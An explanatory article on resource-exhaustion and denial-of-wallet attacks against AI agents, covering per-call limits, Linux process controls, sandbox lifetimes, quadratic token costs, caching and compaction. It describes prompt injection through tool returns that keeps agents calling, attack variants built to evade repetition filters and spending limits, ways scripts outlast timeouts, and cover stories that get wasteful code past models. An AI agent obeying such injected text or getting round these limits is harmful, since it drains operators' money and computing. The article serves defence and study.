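# Resource exhaustion attacks on AI agents: per-call limits, cumulative budgets and quota draining

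## What an AI agent consumes and who pays for it

A resource exhaustion attack makes a computer system use up a limited resource, such as processor time, memory, network capacity or money. AI agents are exposed to these attacks because they make long series of calls to a language model and to other software, and somebody pays for every call. An *agent* here is a language model that repeatedly chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. The *host* is the ordinary software that assembles the model's input, carries out the actions the model requests and decides whether to call the model again. A *run* is everything the agent does in response to one task, from the first model call to the last.

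Most of the limits that operators set on AI agents apply to one call at a time, so a few hundred permitted calls can add up to far more than anyone meant to spend. An attacker who influences what the agent reads can cause this deliberately.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to find out which suppliers have a part in stock. When a buyer types a request, the host combines it with the manufacturer's standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, then sends this input to the provider, the company that runs the model. The provider's software splits the text into *tokens*, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and counts them as input tokens. The model then generates a reply, which the provider counts as output tokens. This first reply is probably a *tool call*, a request in a fixed format for the host to look the part up in a supplier's catalogue.

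Carrying out the tool call uses resources other than tokens. A tool that executes code takes processor time and memory on whichever machine runs it. A search engine or commercial database may charge per query. The call also takes wall-clock time (elapsed real time), which matters if a person or another program is waiting. The tool returns text, such as a page of catalogue entries. The host adds this text to everything it sent before and submits it all as input to the next model call. The loop continues until the model answers without requesting a tool or the host stops it.

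The host resubmits the earlier material because the model retains nothing between calls. Some hosts store the conversation themselves, and others leave that to the provider. *Persistent Billable State* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a study of spending attacks on agents that use tools, points out that in both cases old tool returns can end up in later inputs, where the provider charges for them again.

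Providers commonly set one price for input tokens and a higher one for output tokens. Zhang and colleagues accordingly compute the cost of a run as a sum over its model calls:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \left( p_i\, r^{\text{in}} + o_i\, r^{\text{out}} \right)$$

Here *N* is the number of model calls, *p* and *o* are the input and output tokens of each call, and the two *r* terms are the prices per token. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a first call with 6,000 tokens in and 200 out costs 1.4 cents. If the supplier's catalogue then returns 4,000 tokens, the second call has an input of 10,200 tokens and costs about 2.2 cents, although the model has written no more than before. Many providers discount input they have processed recently, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The formula leaves out tool fees and the host's own computing, so it understates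 the cost of any agent that relies heavily on either.

The owner of the account used for the calls pays the bill. This may be the manufacturer, or a software company that sells the manufacturer an agent at a flat monthly price and absorbs the cost of heavy use. Nobody fixes the amount in advance. Ordinary cloud spending depends on the machines and databases a customer chooses to rent, whereas spending on language models depends on the shape of conversations, according to *Who Cares About LLM costs?*, a Mozilla.ai blog post. Unless the host supplies a running total of usage, the model selects its next action based only on the state of the task, and on that basis one more lookup nearly always seems reasonable.

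### Outside tools and outside text

An agent's tools often belong to somebody else. Developers commonly attach them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced so that developers would not have to write a separate connection for every data source. Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes how the owner of a tool or data source puts it behind an *MCP server*, and an AI application connects to that server as a *client*. The protocol has spread widely. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP developer kits, four times as many as at the start of the year, and over 950 servers in Claude's directory.

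Under MCP, a server's operator decides how much text to return, and the host's operator pays for the model to read it. The protocol recommends that clients check structured results against a format the server has declared, but a result can match that format and still be enormous, or lead the model to make ten more calls. The July 2026 version makes each request to a server self-contained, but the host still decides which earlier results go into the model's next input, and that decision is still where it can control the expense.

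Attackers usually steer somebody else's agent by *prompt injection*, which means placing text in material the agent reads so that it does what they want. This works because the model receives instructions and data in the same stream of tokens, with no reliable marker to separate them. As Trend Micro's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* puts it, "every piece of text the agent reads becomes a candidate instruction". Text that would be harmless in a database row can lead to an action once an agent reads it.

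An attacker who only wants to waste money has an easier job than one who wants to steal data, because they don't have to ask the agent to do anything forbidden. The injected text can be a suggestion to run another search or get a second opinion from another tool, and the agent may still finish the user's task correctly. Zhang and colleagues stress that such an attack does not require the agent's task to change, so defences that look for hijacked tasks or leaking secrets are poorly suited to detecting it.

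### Four kinds of limit

Operators have four main ways to limit what an agent uses, which differ mostly in when the count resets. A *per-call limit* is a ceiling on one model call or one code execution, such as the time and memory limits that an operating system places on a program. A *rate limit* is a ceiling on use per unit of time. A *step cap* is a maximum number of turns in one run, and the related *call budget* is a maximum number of calls to a particular tool or to all tools together. A *cumulative budget* is a ceiling on total use, and the host deducts every call from it.

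Suppose the manufacturer sets one of each, and the stock-checking agent then makes 30 model calls over ten minutes. For simplicity, assume every call has 140,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, so each call costs 30 cents at the prices above.

| Limit | When the count restarts | Setting | What the run used | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-call limit | At the next call | 200,000 input and 10,000 output tokens | 140,000 and 2,000 | Within limit |
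| Rate limit | As time passes | 10 model calls a minute | 3 a minute | Within limit |
| Step cap | At the next run | 40 turns | 30 turns | Within limit |
| Cumulative budget | When the run ends | $5 per run | $9 | Over limit |

A host that enforced the budget would refuse the seventeenth call, because sixteen calls cost $4.80 and one more would bring the total above $5. Without the budget, this configuration would have allowed all thirty calls.

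The other limits do bound the total, but loosely. A call at the per-call limit costs 50 cents, so a run of 40 turns can cost at most $20, four times what the manufacturer had in mind. That maximum covers only a single run. If every incoming email starts a run, a hundred emails could cost $2,000. The rate limit applies to the whole account and allows 14,400 calls a day, which could cost as much as $7,200.

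A rate limit and a cumulative budget differ partly in degree, since a budget of $100 a month also refills. In practice, the difference is whether the window is long enough to cover all the spending the operator cares about. A one-minute window is too short to cover even one run of this agent.

### Denial of service and denial of wallet

A *denial-of-service* attack makes a service unavailable to its legitimate users, traditionally by flooding it with requests. A *denial-of-wallet* attack makes the victim pay for useless computation, even if the service stays up.

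The term "denial of wallet" comes from serverless computing, in which a cloud company runs a customer's small programs on demand, adds machines automatically as requests arrive and bills for running time. Kelly, Glavin and Barrett (2021) gave the attack its first academic treatment in *Denial of Wallet*. They defined it as the intentional, mass and continual triggering of such programs until the bills exhaust the victim's finances. They found the phrase in an earlier industry report on serverless security and knew of no publicly recorded attack.

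Much of that analysis also applies to agents. A spending attack can proceed slowly enough to resemble ordinary traffic and set off no alarm, whereas a flood has to arrive all at once to overwhelm a server. Attacking an agent can also take less effort than attacking a serverless application, where the attacker has to keep sending requests. An agent makes further calls on its own, so one well-placed piece of text may be enough to start a long series.

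Kelly and colleagues also saw that timeouts and throttling stop the bill from growing, but that once an attacker has used up the allowance, legitimate requests fail too, so the denial of wallet becomes a denial of service. Zhang and colleagues describe the same trade-off for agents. An attack can use up a session's authorised spending and interrupt the task, but without a budget the cost keeps rising. A budget therefore limits how much money can be lost, and the rest of the damage becomes unfinished work. This is clearly worthwhile for a $5 stock check, but much less clearly so for an allowance that a whole department shares.

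### How practitioners rank the problem

The best-known ranking of such risks comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation whose lists of software risks many security teams use as checklists. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, the tenth and last entry in OWASP's 2025 list for language-model applications, covers applications that allow "excessive and uncontrolled inferences", an inference being one use of the model to produce output. The category includes denial of service, denial of wallet, and the copying of a model through mass queries, which is theft more than exhaustion. Unbounded Consumption ranks sixth in the 2026 edition, which OWASP (2026) released in August.

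Unbounded Consumption's rise to sixth place is better evidence of growing concern than of growing recorded harm. Earlier editions of the list relied on practitioners' votes. In the 2026 edition, votes carried three-quarters of the weight and records of real incidents carried the rest. The project collected 7,714 incidents, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), an account by a security vendor. Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) attributes the rise of Unbounded Consumption to practitioners who now give more weight to the exhaustion of resources and money. By contrast, Excessive Agency, the entry for systems with too much power to act on their own, rose because votes and incidents agreed. Incident counts are an imperfect measure of risk. Prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten on incidents alone, which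 OWASP attributes to the effort teams spend on blocking it. Inflated bills probably go unreported because a company that overspends has little reason to file a vulnerability report.

The entry's content changed along with its rank. The fifteen countermeasures in the 2025 text include rate limits, timeouts and a restriction on total actions, but no spending cap. The 2026 text, as Invicti reports it, centres on the imbalance between what an attack costs the attacker and what it costs the victim. It treats request counting as insufficient and calls for controls based on tokens, spending caps, and "circuit breakers" that halt an agent automatically. In a passage that SC Media quotes, the cost of a turn rises from about $0.001 at the start of a session to about $0.50 by turn 100, with no single request large enough to trigger a rate limit. If the cost rises linearly, a 100-turn session costs about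 $25, and eight such sessions cost more than $200.

### Who causes the overspending

The attacker may be a user of the agent, who can easily write requests that take a lot of computation to answer. Some models reason at length before they reply, and a short addition to an ordinary question can make them generate far more reasoning than the question needs. Someone with a stolen access key can send the same kinds of requests at the key owner's expense.

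The operator of a tool can attack an agent with little other access. The attacker whom Zhang and colleagues study controls only the text that one remote tool returns, either by running the tool or by having broken into it, and has no password, no access to the victim's files or network, and no view of the agent's instructions. The author of a malicious web page needs even less, only for an agent to come across the page. The security company Forcepoint has simulated an agent that follows an endless supply of "related topics" from a poisoned source, though it told SC Media that it had not yet seen this happen outside a demonstration.

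Unexpectedly high bills often involve no attacker. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports a claim by Portal26, a company that sells token budgets for agents and so has an interest in the problem, that agents can fall into loops, query a system far more than they need to, or widen a task beyond its original scope. Even an agent that works as designed can run up an unexpected bill when more people use it, sessions get longer, and each action triggers three or four model calls where it used to trigger one. On an invoice, these cases look much like an attack, and companies may not be set up to tell them apart. Jyotika Singh, the Forcepoint researcher behind the simulation, observes that security teams rarely watch billing dashboards and that finance departments rarely review how an agent works.

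## Limits on a single code execution

Operating systems rationed processor time and memory among programs decades before language models existed, and a host can apply the same controls to a script that an agent has just written. These controls work well against a single script that uses too much, but nearly all of them measure one program's use or the use at one moment, rather than the total over the agent's run.

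Suppose the manufacturer's stock-checking agent writes a Python script to compare suppliers' prices. The host runs it in a *sandbox*, an environment isolated from the rest of the machine. The script becomes a *process*, a running program with its own memory, and can start more processes. The *kernel*, the core of the operating system, divides processor time and memory among these processes. Sandboxes usually run Linux, whose kernel has one set of controls for individual processes and another for groups of processes.

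### Process limits

Each resource limit on a Linux process has a soft value, which the kernel enforces, and a hard value, which caps the soft one, according to the *getrlimit(2)* manual page. An unprivileged process can raise its soft limit up to the hard limit, so a host that runs untrusted code has to set the hard limit.

`RLIMIT_CPU` caps the seconds of processor time that one process may use. At the soft limit, the kernel sends the process a signal that normally ends it. If the program catches the signal and keeps running, the kernel resends it every second until the process reaches the hard limit, then kills the process. This stops an endless loop but not a script that waits forever for a server's reply, because a waiting process uses almost no processor time.

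`RLIMIT_AS` caps a process's address space, meaning the memory addresses it has claimed. A request that would exceed the cap fails, and most programs then exit with an error. This stops a script that keeps claiming memory, but the limit applies to each process separately. Ten processes, each limited to 1 GiB, can together claim 10 GiB.

`RLIMIT_NPROC` protects against a *fork bomb*, a program that starts copies of itself, which do the same, until the machine can't start new processes. The kernel counts the threads (separate strands of execution within processes) belonging to one user account and refuses to start another process above the limit. It doesn't enforce the limit for the administrator's account or for processes with certain administrative privileges, so the limit doesn't protect a sandbox that runs scripts as administrator.

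A new process inherits its parent's limits, but its count of processor time starts at zero. A script can therefore stay under `RLIMIT_CPU` indefinitely by periodically passing its work to a new process.

### Control groups and timeouts

A *control group* applies common limits to a set of processes, including any that they start later. The Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* describes the setting `cpu.max`, which specifies a period and how much processor time the group may use in each one. The default period is a tenth of a second, so a limit of two-tenths of a second per period lets the group use the equivalent of two processor cores. An endless loop inside the group keeps running, but it can't take all the processor time from other programs on the machine.

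`memory.max` caps the total memory used by all processes in the group. If the group reaches the cap and the kernel can't free any of its memory, the kernel kills a process in the group. An option makes it kill the whole group instead, which avoids leaving a program partly running. `pids.max` caps the number of processes and threads in the group. It is a separate control because a fork bomb is likely to run out of process slots before it reaches a memory limit. Both limits default to "max", which means no limit.

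None of this helps with the script that waits for a reply, so the host also needs a *wall-clock timeout*, which ends a call after a fixed time, whatever the script is doing. If the host then kills only the process it started, a background process that the script launched can keep running. On Linux, `cgroup.kill` prevents this by killing every process in a group, even if new ones are appearing at the same moment.

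| Control | What it counts | Applies to | Harm it stops | When the count falls or restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `RLIMIT_CPU` | Seconds of processor time | One process | Endless loop | Zero for each new process |
| `RLIMIT_AS` | Address space | One process | One process filling memory | When the process frees memory or exits |
| `RLIMIT_NPROC` | Existing threads | One user account | Fork bomb | As threads exit |
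| `cpu.max` | Processor time per period | A group | Crowding out other programs | Every period |
| `memory.max` | Memory in use | A group | Any number of processes filling memory | When the group releases memory |
| `pids.max` | Existing processes and threads | A group | Fork bomb | As they exit |
| Wall-clock timeout | Elapsed time | One call | Hanging call or endless loop | At the next call |

### What 500 permitted calls can use

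Whether a per-call limit also bounds a whole run depends on whether the resource is released when each call ends. A script releases its memory and process slots when it ends, but processor time and database query fees can't be recovered, so they add up over the run. If an agent runs 500 scripts one after another, each with a memory limit of 2 GiB, and every script ends cleanly, the run never occupies more than 2 GiB at any moment.

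Time limits don't carry over in this way. If *n* is the number of calls, *c* the number of cores and *T* the timeout in seconds, the most processor time the run can use is

$$U_{\max} = n \times c \times T$$

With two cores and a 60-second timeout, one call can use at most 120 CPU-seconds (seconds of one core's time). Five hundred such calls can use 60,000 CPU-seconds, or about 16.7 core-hours, without any call exceeding its limits.

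Those calls take eight hours and 20 minutes if the agent runs them one at a time. If it can run 20 at once, they take 25 minutes but occupy 40 cores and up to 40 GiB of memory. At that pace, the agent could make 10,000 calls and use 333 core-hours in eight hours and 20 minutes. Parallel calls therefore weaken the memory limit as well as the time limit. The host can restore an overall memory limit by placing all the sandboxes in one parent control group with its own memory cap. A cap on the parent's `cpu.max` would slow the calls down, but it limits only the rate of CPU use, so the total would keep growing for as long as the agent continued.

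The kernel reports the total processor time a group of processes has used in a read-only file called `cpu.stat`, but `cpu.max` has no counterpart that stops a group at a given total. Linux also has a limit on processor time for urgent "real-time" processes, but the count returns to zero each time the process pauses to wait for something. According to *getrlimit(2)*, that limit is meant to stop a runaway process from locking up the system. Most of the other controls can be understood the same way, as keeping a machine usable from one second to the next rather than keeping a month's use within a budget.

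An agent may well make hundreds of calls, partly because it can treat a limit as one more problem to solve. *Code Interpreter*, OpenAI's documentation for its hosted sandbox, presents it as useful that a model can keep rewriting and rerunning failing code until it succeeds. Users often want this, but if the task can't finish within the timeout, the agent may replace one endless script with a long series of scripts that each stop after a minute. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* describes a partial remedy in the newest version of its hosted sandbox. The tool's description includes the 90-second limit on certain pieces of Python code, so that the model can plan long computations around it.

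On a hosted service, processor time alone is unlikely to produce an alarming bill. Anthropic charges $0.05 an hour for a container, its name for a sandbox, after 1,550 free hours per organisation each month. Each container has one processor, so 16.7 core-hours would cost about 83 cents. The model calls needed to write 500 scripts would cost more, about $11 even at 2.2 cents each, the price of the small second call in the earlier stock-checking example. For a company that runs sandboxes on its own servers, the greater danger is that other work has to wait for a free core.

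Processor time is also a poor measure of how much a script can spend. In recent versions of Anthropic's tool, code inside the sandbox can call the agent's other tools directly. One script could send dozens of queries to a database that charges per query, and use hardly any processor time while waiting for the answers. None of the controls in the table counts those queries.

### Sandboxes that persist between calls

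Hosted tools often keep the sandbox between calls, because an agent that has cleaned a large data file in one call usually needs it in the next. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the developer supplies the identifier of an earlier one. A reused container keeps its files, and with newer versions of the tool it can also keep Python variables. Anthropic saves the container's state after about five minutes of inactivity, and the developer can restore it for up to 30 days after the container was created.

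When a sandbox persists between calls, disk use accumulates across them, as processor time does. Anthropic's container has 5 GiB of storage, so if every call leaves behind 10 MiB of temporary files, 512 calls fill it. The next call then fails for lack of space, even if it is legitimate. The process limit `RLIMIT_FSIZE` caps the size of each file a process creates, but not how many files a script may write. Starting every call in a fresh sandbox solves the problem, but the agent then has to reload its data and perhaps repeat earlier computations.

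Memory can accumulate too. If the Python interpreter stays alive, a table that it loaded in the first call may still occupy memory in the fiftieth. A cap on the whole container still limits the total, but the retained data leaves less room for later calls. A sandbox operator can lose even that protection by mistake, by keeping one interpreter alive but moving it into a new control group for each call. According to the Linux kernel documentation, memory stays charged to the group in which a process first used it, even if the process moves. Each new group would start with almost no memory charged to it, while the interpreter still held everything it had loaded before. A memory cap on a parent of all these groups would still limit the total.

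Background processes are a bigger problem for the core-hours calculation. The figure of 120 CPU-seconds per call is right only if everything the script started ends with the call. If background processes survive and a two-core sandbox lasts eight hours, a single call could start a process that uses 57,600 CPU-seconds, almost as much as the 500 calls together. The timeout then limits how long the agent waits for an answer, but not how long the background process runs.

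The rules for ending a sandbox therefore matter as much as the rules for ending a call, and they differ between providers. OpenAI discards a container after 20 minutes without use, but any operation on the container restarts the 20 minutes, so an agent that does something every few minutes can keep it open. The container's memory limit, between 1 GB and 64 GB, is fixed for as long as it exists. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sets a firmer time limit in its AgentCore Code Interpreter. According to AWS's *Session management*, a session lasts 15 minutes by default and eight hours at most, and its files are deleted when it ends. The session ends at the set time regardless of activity, according to AWS's developer reference. ComputeSDK, whose software connects programs to hosted sandboxes, adds that files on AgentCore persist between commands but background processes end with the call that started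 them.

Of these controls, a fixed session lifetime comes closest to a cumulative limit. A session with two cores and an eight-hour lifetime can use at most 16 core-hours, however many calls the agent makes. But this limit applies to each session separately, and AWS allows several sessions to run at once. An agent that can open new sessions freely can keep adding to its total usage, just as it could by making more calls under a per-call limit.

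### Relying on the model to refuse

*Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025) tested whether models decline to write wasteful code, using 1,260 requests for code that puts heavy demands on processor time, memory or disk space. Sixty are direct, and the other 1,200 combine 60 further tasks with 20 cover stories, such as a routine performance test. Chua sent the requests to seven commercial models with access to their providers' own sandboxes, let the models run whatever code they wrote, and used GPT-4.1 to classify the results.

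| Model | Refused | Carried out | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% |
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% |

In the remaining cases the model asked a question, offered a safer alternative or wrote code that didn't do what was requested. Refusals were rare, and o4-mini, which refused most often, also carried out the most requests. Timeouts stopped far more scripts than refusals, especially on Google's Gemini models. Google had a documented limit of 30 seconds, whereas Chua found no published limit for OpenAI. The same script could therefore time out on one service and finish on another, so the table doesn't reliably show which company's models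 are more careful. Chua's test also had a cut-off, which the paper gives as five minutes in one place and three in another.

Chua concludes that disguising a request with a cover story gets it past the models' defences, but the evidence is fairly weak because the direct and disguised requests contain different tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash refused none of the 60 direct requests, so it had hardly any defence to get past. A low refusal rate is also not obviously a fault, because Chua kept the tasks within the usual limits of a sandbox, and an engineer might reasonably ask for some of them, such as finding the largest array that fits in 2 GiB.

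These results are also old. Newer models have replaced all seven, and the examples in OpenAI's sandbox documentation now use GPT-6 Astra. Later research covers a wider range of attacks and tests but has not repeated Chua's test on current models. In *CIBER*, Ba, Li and Li (2026) attacked six models in two code interpreters, then checked the sandbox for real effects, such as multiplying processes. They argue that tests which read only the model's reply can count a successful attack as safe because the reply contains a refusal. Attacks that described harmful code in words succeeded 62.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for attacks that supplied the code itself, though these rates cover many kinds of harm besides exhaustion. In *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, Young and Moody (2026) reviewed 13 sets of test requests, including Chua's, and found that their refusal rates were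 constructed too differently to compare. They also criticise the lack of human judgements for checking the labels that models assign.

Current models may refuse wasteful requests more often, but even refusing all of them would leave much of the problem in place. An agent can write an endless loop by mistake while carrying out an ordinary request, and no general method can determine from a program's text whether it will ever finish. A timeout stops such a program regardless of how the request was worded. It does not prevent waste that appears only in the total, as when an agent runs 500 one-minute scripts that may each be sensible.

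### Charging the activity instead of the process

Web servers ran into a similar difficulty in the 1990s. Operating systems isolated processes from one another and also tracked resource use by process. But a single server process might handle thousands of visitors at once, and answering one visitor might involve several processes, since servers often passed a request to a separate program that built the page. Tracking by process therefore couldn't show which visitor was using the machine. *Resource Containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) proposed tracking resource use by *independent activity* instead, meaning any work that an application needs to account for separately, such as handling one request.

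Their *resource container* is essentially an account of the resources a piece of work uses, whichever thread or program does the work. It is unrelated to the containers that providers rent out today. When a server thread switches from one visitor to another, the server tells the kernel to count the thread's resource use against a different account. When the server passes a request to another program, it passes the account too. Accounts can be nested, and a parent's limits apply to all its children. An administrator can therefore restrict a whole class of requests without knowing how the server divides up its work.

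Banga and colleagues wanted this accounting partly because of denial-of-service attacks. They found that on an unmodified system, four simultaneous requests, each for a page that took about two seconds of processor time to build, cut the server's output of ordinary pages to 44% of its maximum. The accounting added little overhead. Creating a resource container took 2.36 microseconds, compared with 338 microseconds of processor time to serve one small file.

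It makes sense to measure an agent's resource use over a whole run. For the stock check, that includes the 500 scripts, any background processes they leave behind and any new sandboxes the agent opens. The total would be 16.7 core-hours, which per-call measurement misses because each call takes an unremarkable minute. Linux control groups can do part of this because they can be nested and report a combined total. But an agent's work is usually spread over several companies' machines. The model runs at one provider, the script may run at another, and a supplier's database runs somewhere else, so no single kernel can measure it all. The host handles the agent's requests to each of them, so it is the natural place to record the run's total use and deduct each call from the remaining budget.

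## How cost grows over a sequence of calls

Each model call in a run usually has a larger input than the one before, so the total cost grows faster than the number of calls. An attacker can exploit this with tool returns of ordinary size.

### Paying for the same text many times

The host resends earlier tool results with every model call, so the manufacturer pays for each result repeatedly. By the fiftieth call of a stock check, it has paid for the first supplier's catalogue entries 49 times.

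OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens in a chain of responses as input, even if it stores the conversation and the developer sends only the identifier of the previous response. Similarly, according to Anthropic's *Pricing*, web search results count as input both in the turn that retrieves them and in later turns.

Let *P* be the starting input, which consists of the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the user's request. Let *T* be the number of tokens that each tool return adds. The first call has an input of *P*, the second *P* + *T*, the third *P* + 2*T*, and the *N*th *P* + (*N* − 1)*T*. Adding these up gives the formula that Zhang and colleagues use:

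$$\text{Total input} = N P + \frac{N(N-1)}{2}\, T$$

The fraction is the total number of times the host resubmits tool returns. The first return appears in *N* − 1 later inputs, the second in *N* − 2, and so on down to the last, which appears in one. The formula treats all returns as the same size and leaves out the model's own replies, which the host usually resubmits too.

Suppose *P* is 2,000 tokens, *T* is 1,000 and the agent makes 50 calls. The first term comes to 100,000 tokens and the second to 1,225,000, for a total of 1,325,000. The largest single input, on the last call, is only 51,000 tokens. It contains all the text from the earlier inputs, so the model has processed each token about 26 times on average. At $2 per million tokens, the 50 inputs cost $2.65, whereas processing each token once would cost about 10 cents.

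Doubling the number of calls to 100 raises the total to 5,150,000 tokens, almost four times as many, although the largest input only doubles. Doubling the size of each return raises the total to 2,550,000, just under twice as many. An attacker therefore gains more by prolonging a run than by enlarging each return. A return also adds more to the total the earlier it arrives. In a 50-call run, a 10,000-token return adds 490,000 tokens if it arrives first and 10,000 if it arrives last.

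### What a size limit still allows

A per-call input limit stops this run only when a single input exceeds the limit. Under the manufacturer's limit of 200,000 tokens, the agent can make 199 calls, using 20.1 million input tokens at a cost of about $40, before the host refuses the 200th call.

The model's *context window*, the most text it can handle in one call, also limits a run, but less tightly as windows grow. Anthropic's newer models accept a million tokens at the standard price per token. With a window that large, the same run could continue for about 1,000 calls and use 500 million input tokens, which would cost roughly $1,000 without discounts.

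The operator could limit the size of each tool return instead, but the agent may respond by making more calls. exe.dev's *expensively quadratic*, a post by the company behind the coding agent Shelley, calls it a mistake to withhold large outputs, because the agent will read the whole file anyway and may as well do so in one call as in five. Suppose the conversation has 50,000 tokens and the agent wants a 10,000-token file. If the tool returns the whole file, the next input has 60,000 tokens. If it returns 2,000 tokens at a time, the agent needs five calls, and the inputs that follow them total 280,000 tokens.

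A cap on returns is still worth having, because a hostile tool might return far more than any useful file contains. But a cap on its own can raise the maximum bill. Suppose the manufacturer cuts each return from 1,000 tokens to 500, and the only other limit is the 200,000-token input limit. The conversation then takes longer to reach that limit, so the agent can make 397 calls and use 40 million tokens, twice as many as before. If the number of calls were fixed at 50, the same cut would nearly halve the total.

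### What caching changes

These figures assume the provider charges full price every time. Many providers offer *prompt caching*, in which they store the result of processing the start of an input and reuse it when a later input begins with exactly the same tokens. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the normal input price to store text for five minutes. On most of its models, reading the text back costs a tenth of the normal price, and on Claude Fable 5.1 it costs a fortieth.

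The table shows what the same run costs at Anthropic's prices for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which are $2 per million ordinary input tokens, $2.50 per million tokens stored in the cache and $0.20 per million read back from it. It covers the case where each call follows the last within five minutes and all earlier text is still in the cache.

| Calls | Largest input | Total input | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
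|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51,000 | 1,325,000 | $2.65 | $0.38 |
| 100 | 101,000 | 5,150,000 | $10.30 | $1.26 |
| 200 | 201,000 | 20,300,000 | $40.60 | $4.52 |

Caching removes more than 85% of the cost in each row, but the cost still more than triples each time the number of calls doubles. The agent writes each token to the cache only once but rereads it on later calls, so cache reads make up two-thirds of the bill with caching at 50 calls and almost nine-tenths at 200.

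Real sessions show the same pattern. In a coding session that cost exe.dev $12.93, cache reads accounted for half the cost by 27,500 tokens and 87% by the end. The blog post *Watch out for cache read costs* works through a 100-turn run on Claude Opus 5 in which cache reads alone cost $16.31. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides more systematic evidence from agents run on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. In its detailed analysis of Claude Sonnet 4.5, cache reads were the largest cost in every phase, from planning to final checks, even though each cached token was far cheaper than an output token.

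Published savings from caching may not apply during an attack. In *Don't Break the Cache*, Lumer, Nizar and colleagues (2026) measured more than 500 sessions of a web research agent and found that caching cut costs by 41% to 80%, depending on the model. But every session began with 10,000 tokens of instructions, and caching those alone saved about as much as caching the whole conversation. The measured savings therefore came mainly from the starting instructions, whereas a hostile tool lengthens the text that follows them.

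The discount is also easy to lose. A timestamp at the start of the instructions changes with every call, so nothing after it matches the cache. A change in the list of available tools can have the same effect. With five-minute storage, a tool that takes six minutes to reply lets the cache expire, and the host has to store the whole conversation again. For 50,000 tokens on Sonnet 5.5, this costs 12.5 cents instead of 1 cent. Savings also vary by provider. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, caching halved the cost of sessions on Mistral's service but saved only 0.9% on Groq's, where 2% of input tokens came from the cache.

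### What compaction changes

Caching lowers the price of old text, while *context compaction* reduces how much of it the host sends. The host can delete the oldest messages, clear old tool returns or have a model write a summary. If it keeps every input below a fixed size *W*, then *N* calls use at most *N* × *W* input tokens, so the total grows at most in proportion to the number of calls. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) points out that the advantage over resending everything grows with the length of the conversation. With a 20,000-token limit per input, the 200-call run uses at most 4 million tokens instead of 20.3 million.

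Some agents never resend the full history. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) describes a system whose coordinating model receives a fresh input each turn, containing the original question, an initial plan and a short record of each completed action. The record grows with every action, so total input still grows quadratically in principle, but *T* is now the length of a brief note instead of a whole tool return.

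Compaction interferes with caching because rewriting the history changes the text that the cache has to match. If the host rewrites the conversation before every call and nothing stays cached, the 4 million tokens cost $8 at Sonnet 5.5's full input price, compared with $4.52 for resending the entire history from the cache. At these prices, compacting before every call becomes cheaper only after more than 350 calls. A host that compacts occasionally spends much less because it keeps the cache discount between compactions.

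*Beyond Token Savings* (Satish, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off in nearly 35,000 runs on coding tasks, using three models and assuming that cached input costs a tenth of the normal price. On SWE-bench with a Qwen model, clearing old tool returns once the history reached a set size cut the input bill to 71% of what it was with the full history, while clearing them after every step cut it only to 95%. The agent solved about as many tasks either way. On a second set of longer command-line tasks, some forms of compaction used fewer tokens than the full history but cost more.

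Compaction can also remove something the agent needs. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites an experiment in which removing 38.4% of tool-output tokens raised the bill by 6.8%, because the agent spent extra turns working out what was missing and reading it again. By contrast, *The Complexity Trap* (2025) reports that hiding or summarising old tool outputs cut costs by more than half without significantly reducing performance. The saving evidently depends on the task, the model and the timing of compaction, so operators would have to measure it on their own agents.

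A full context window also acts as an unintended limit on a run, and compaction removes that limit. In *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026), agents with and without compaction used the same number of tokens overall, partly because the compacted agent kept working on tasks that the other abandoned when its window ran out. Compaction was useful there because the cost per solved task fell by 13%. If an attacker traps an agent in a loop, however, compaction makes spending grow more slowly but allows it to continue indefinitely.

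### Measuring an attack

Zhang and colleagues tested how much an attacker who controls only what an approved tool returns could increase this growth. Each result looks relevant to an ordinary task, such as searching documents or checking the weather, but also gives the agent a reason to continue. They tried six versions of the attack.

| Attack | What the tool does | Priced sessions | Median cost | Highest cost |
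|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | It returns a block of padding and encourages another call. | 16 | $1.29 | $3.40 |
| Polymorphic | It varies the format and length of the padding to avoid filters that look for repetition. | 14 | $1.07 | $2.99 |
| Cross-tool | It sends the agent on to other tools, so that no single tool's record shows the whole loop. | 3 | $0.36 | $1.07 |
| Stealth | It keeps the early returns small and enlarges them once the work looks routine. | 19 | $0.58 | $0.72 |
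| Weaponised output | It leads the model to write at length, which uses expensive output tokens. | 3 | $0.06 | $0.81 |
| Adaptive | It enlarges the returns while the agent keeps calling, but tries to stay below any limit. | 14 | $0.08 | $1.37 |
| None | It behaves normally. | 9 | $0.01 | $0.025 |

Of the 69 attack sessions with a price, 51 cost more than 10 cents, while none of the nine ordinary sessions cost more than 2.5 cents. These figures use list prices without caching discounts. The comparison group is small, and longer legitimate work would cost more. Still, the gap is wide, and the attacker could repeat the attack whenever an agent used the tool.

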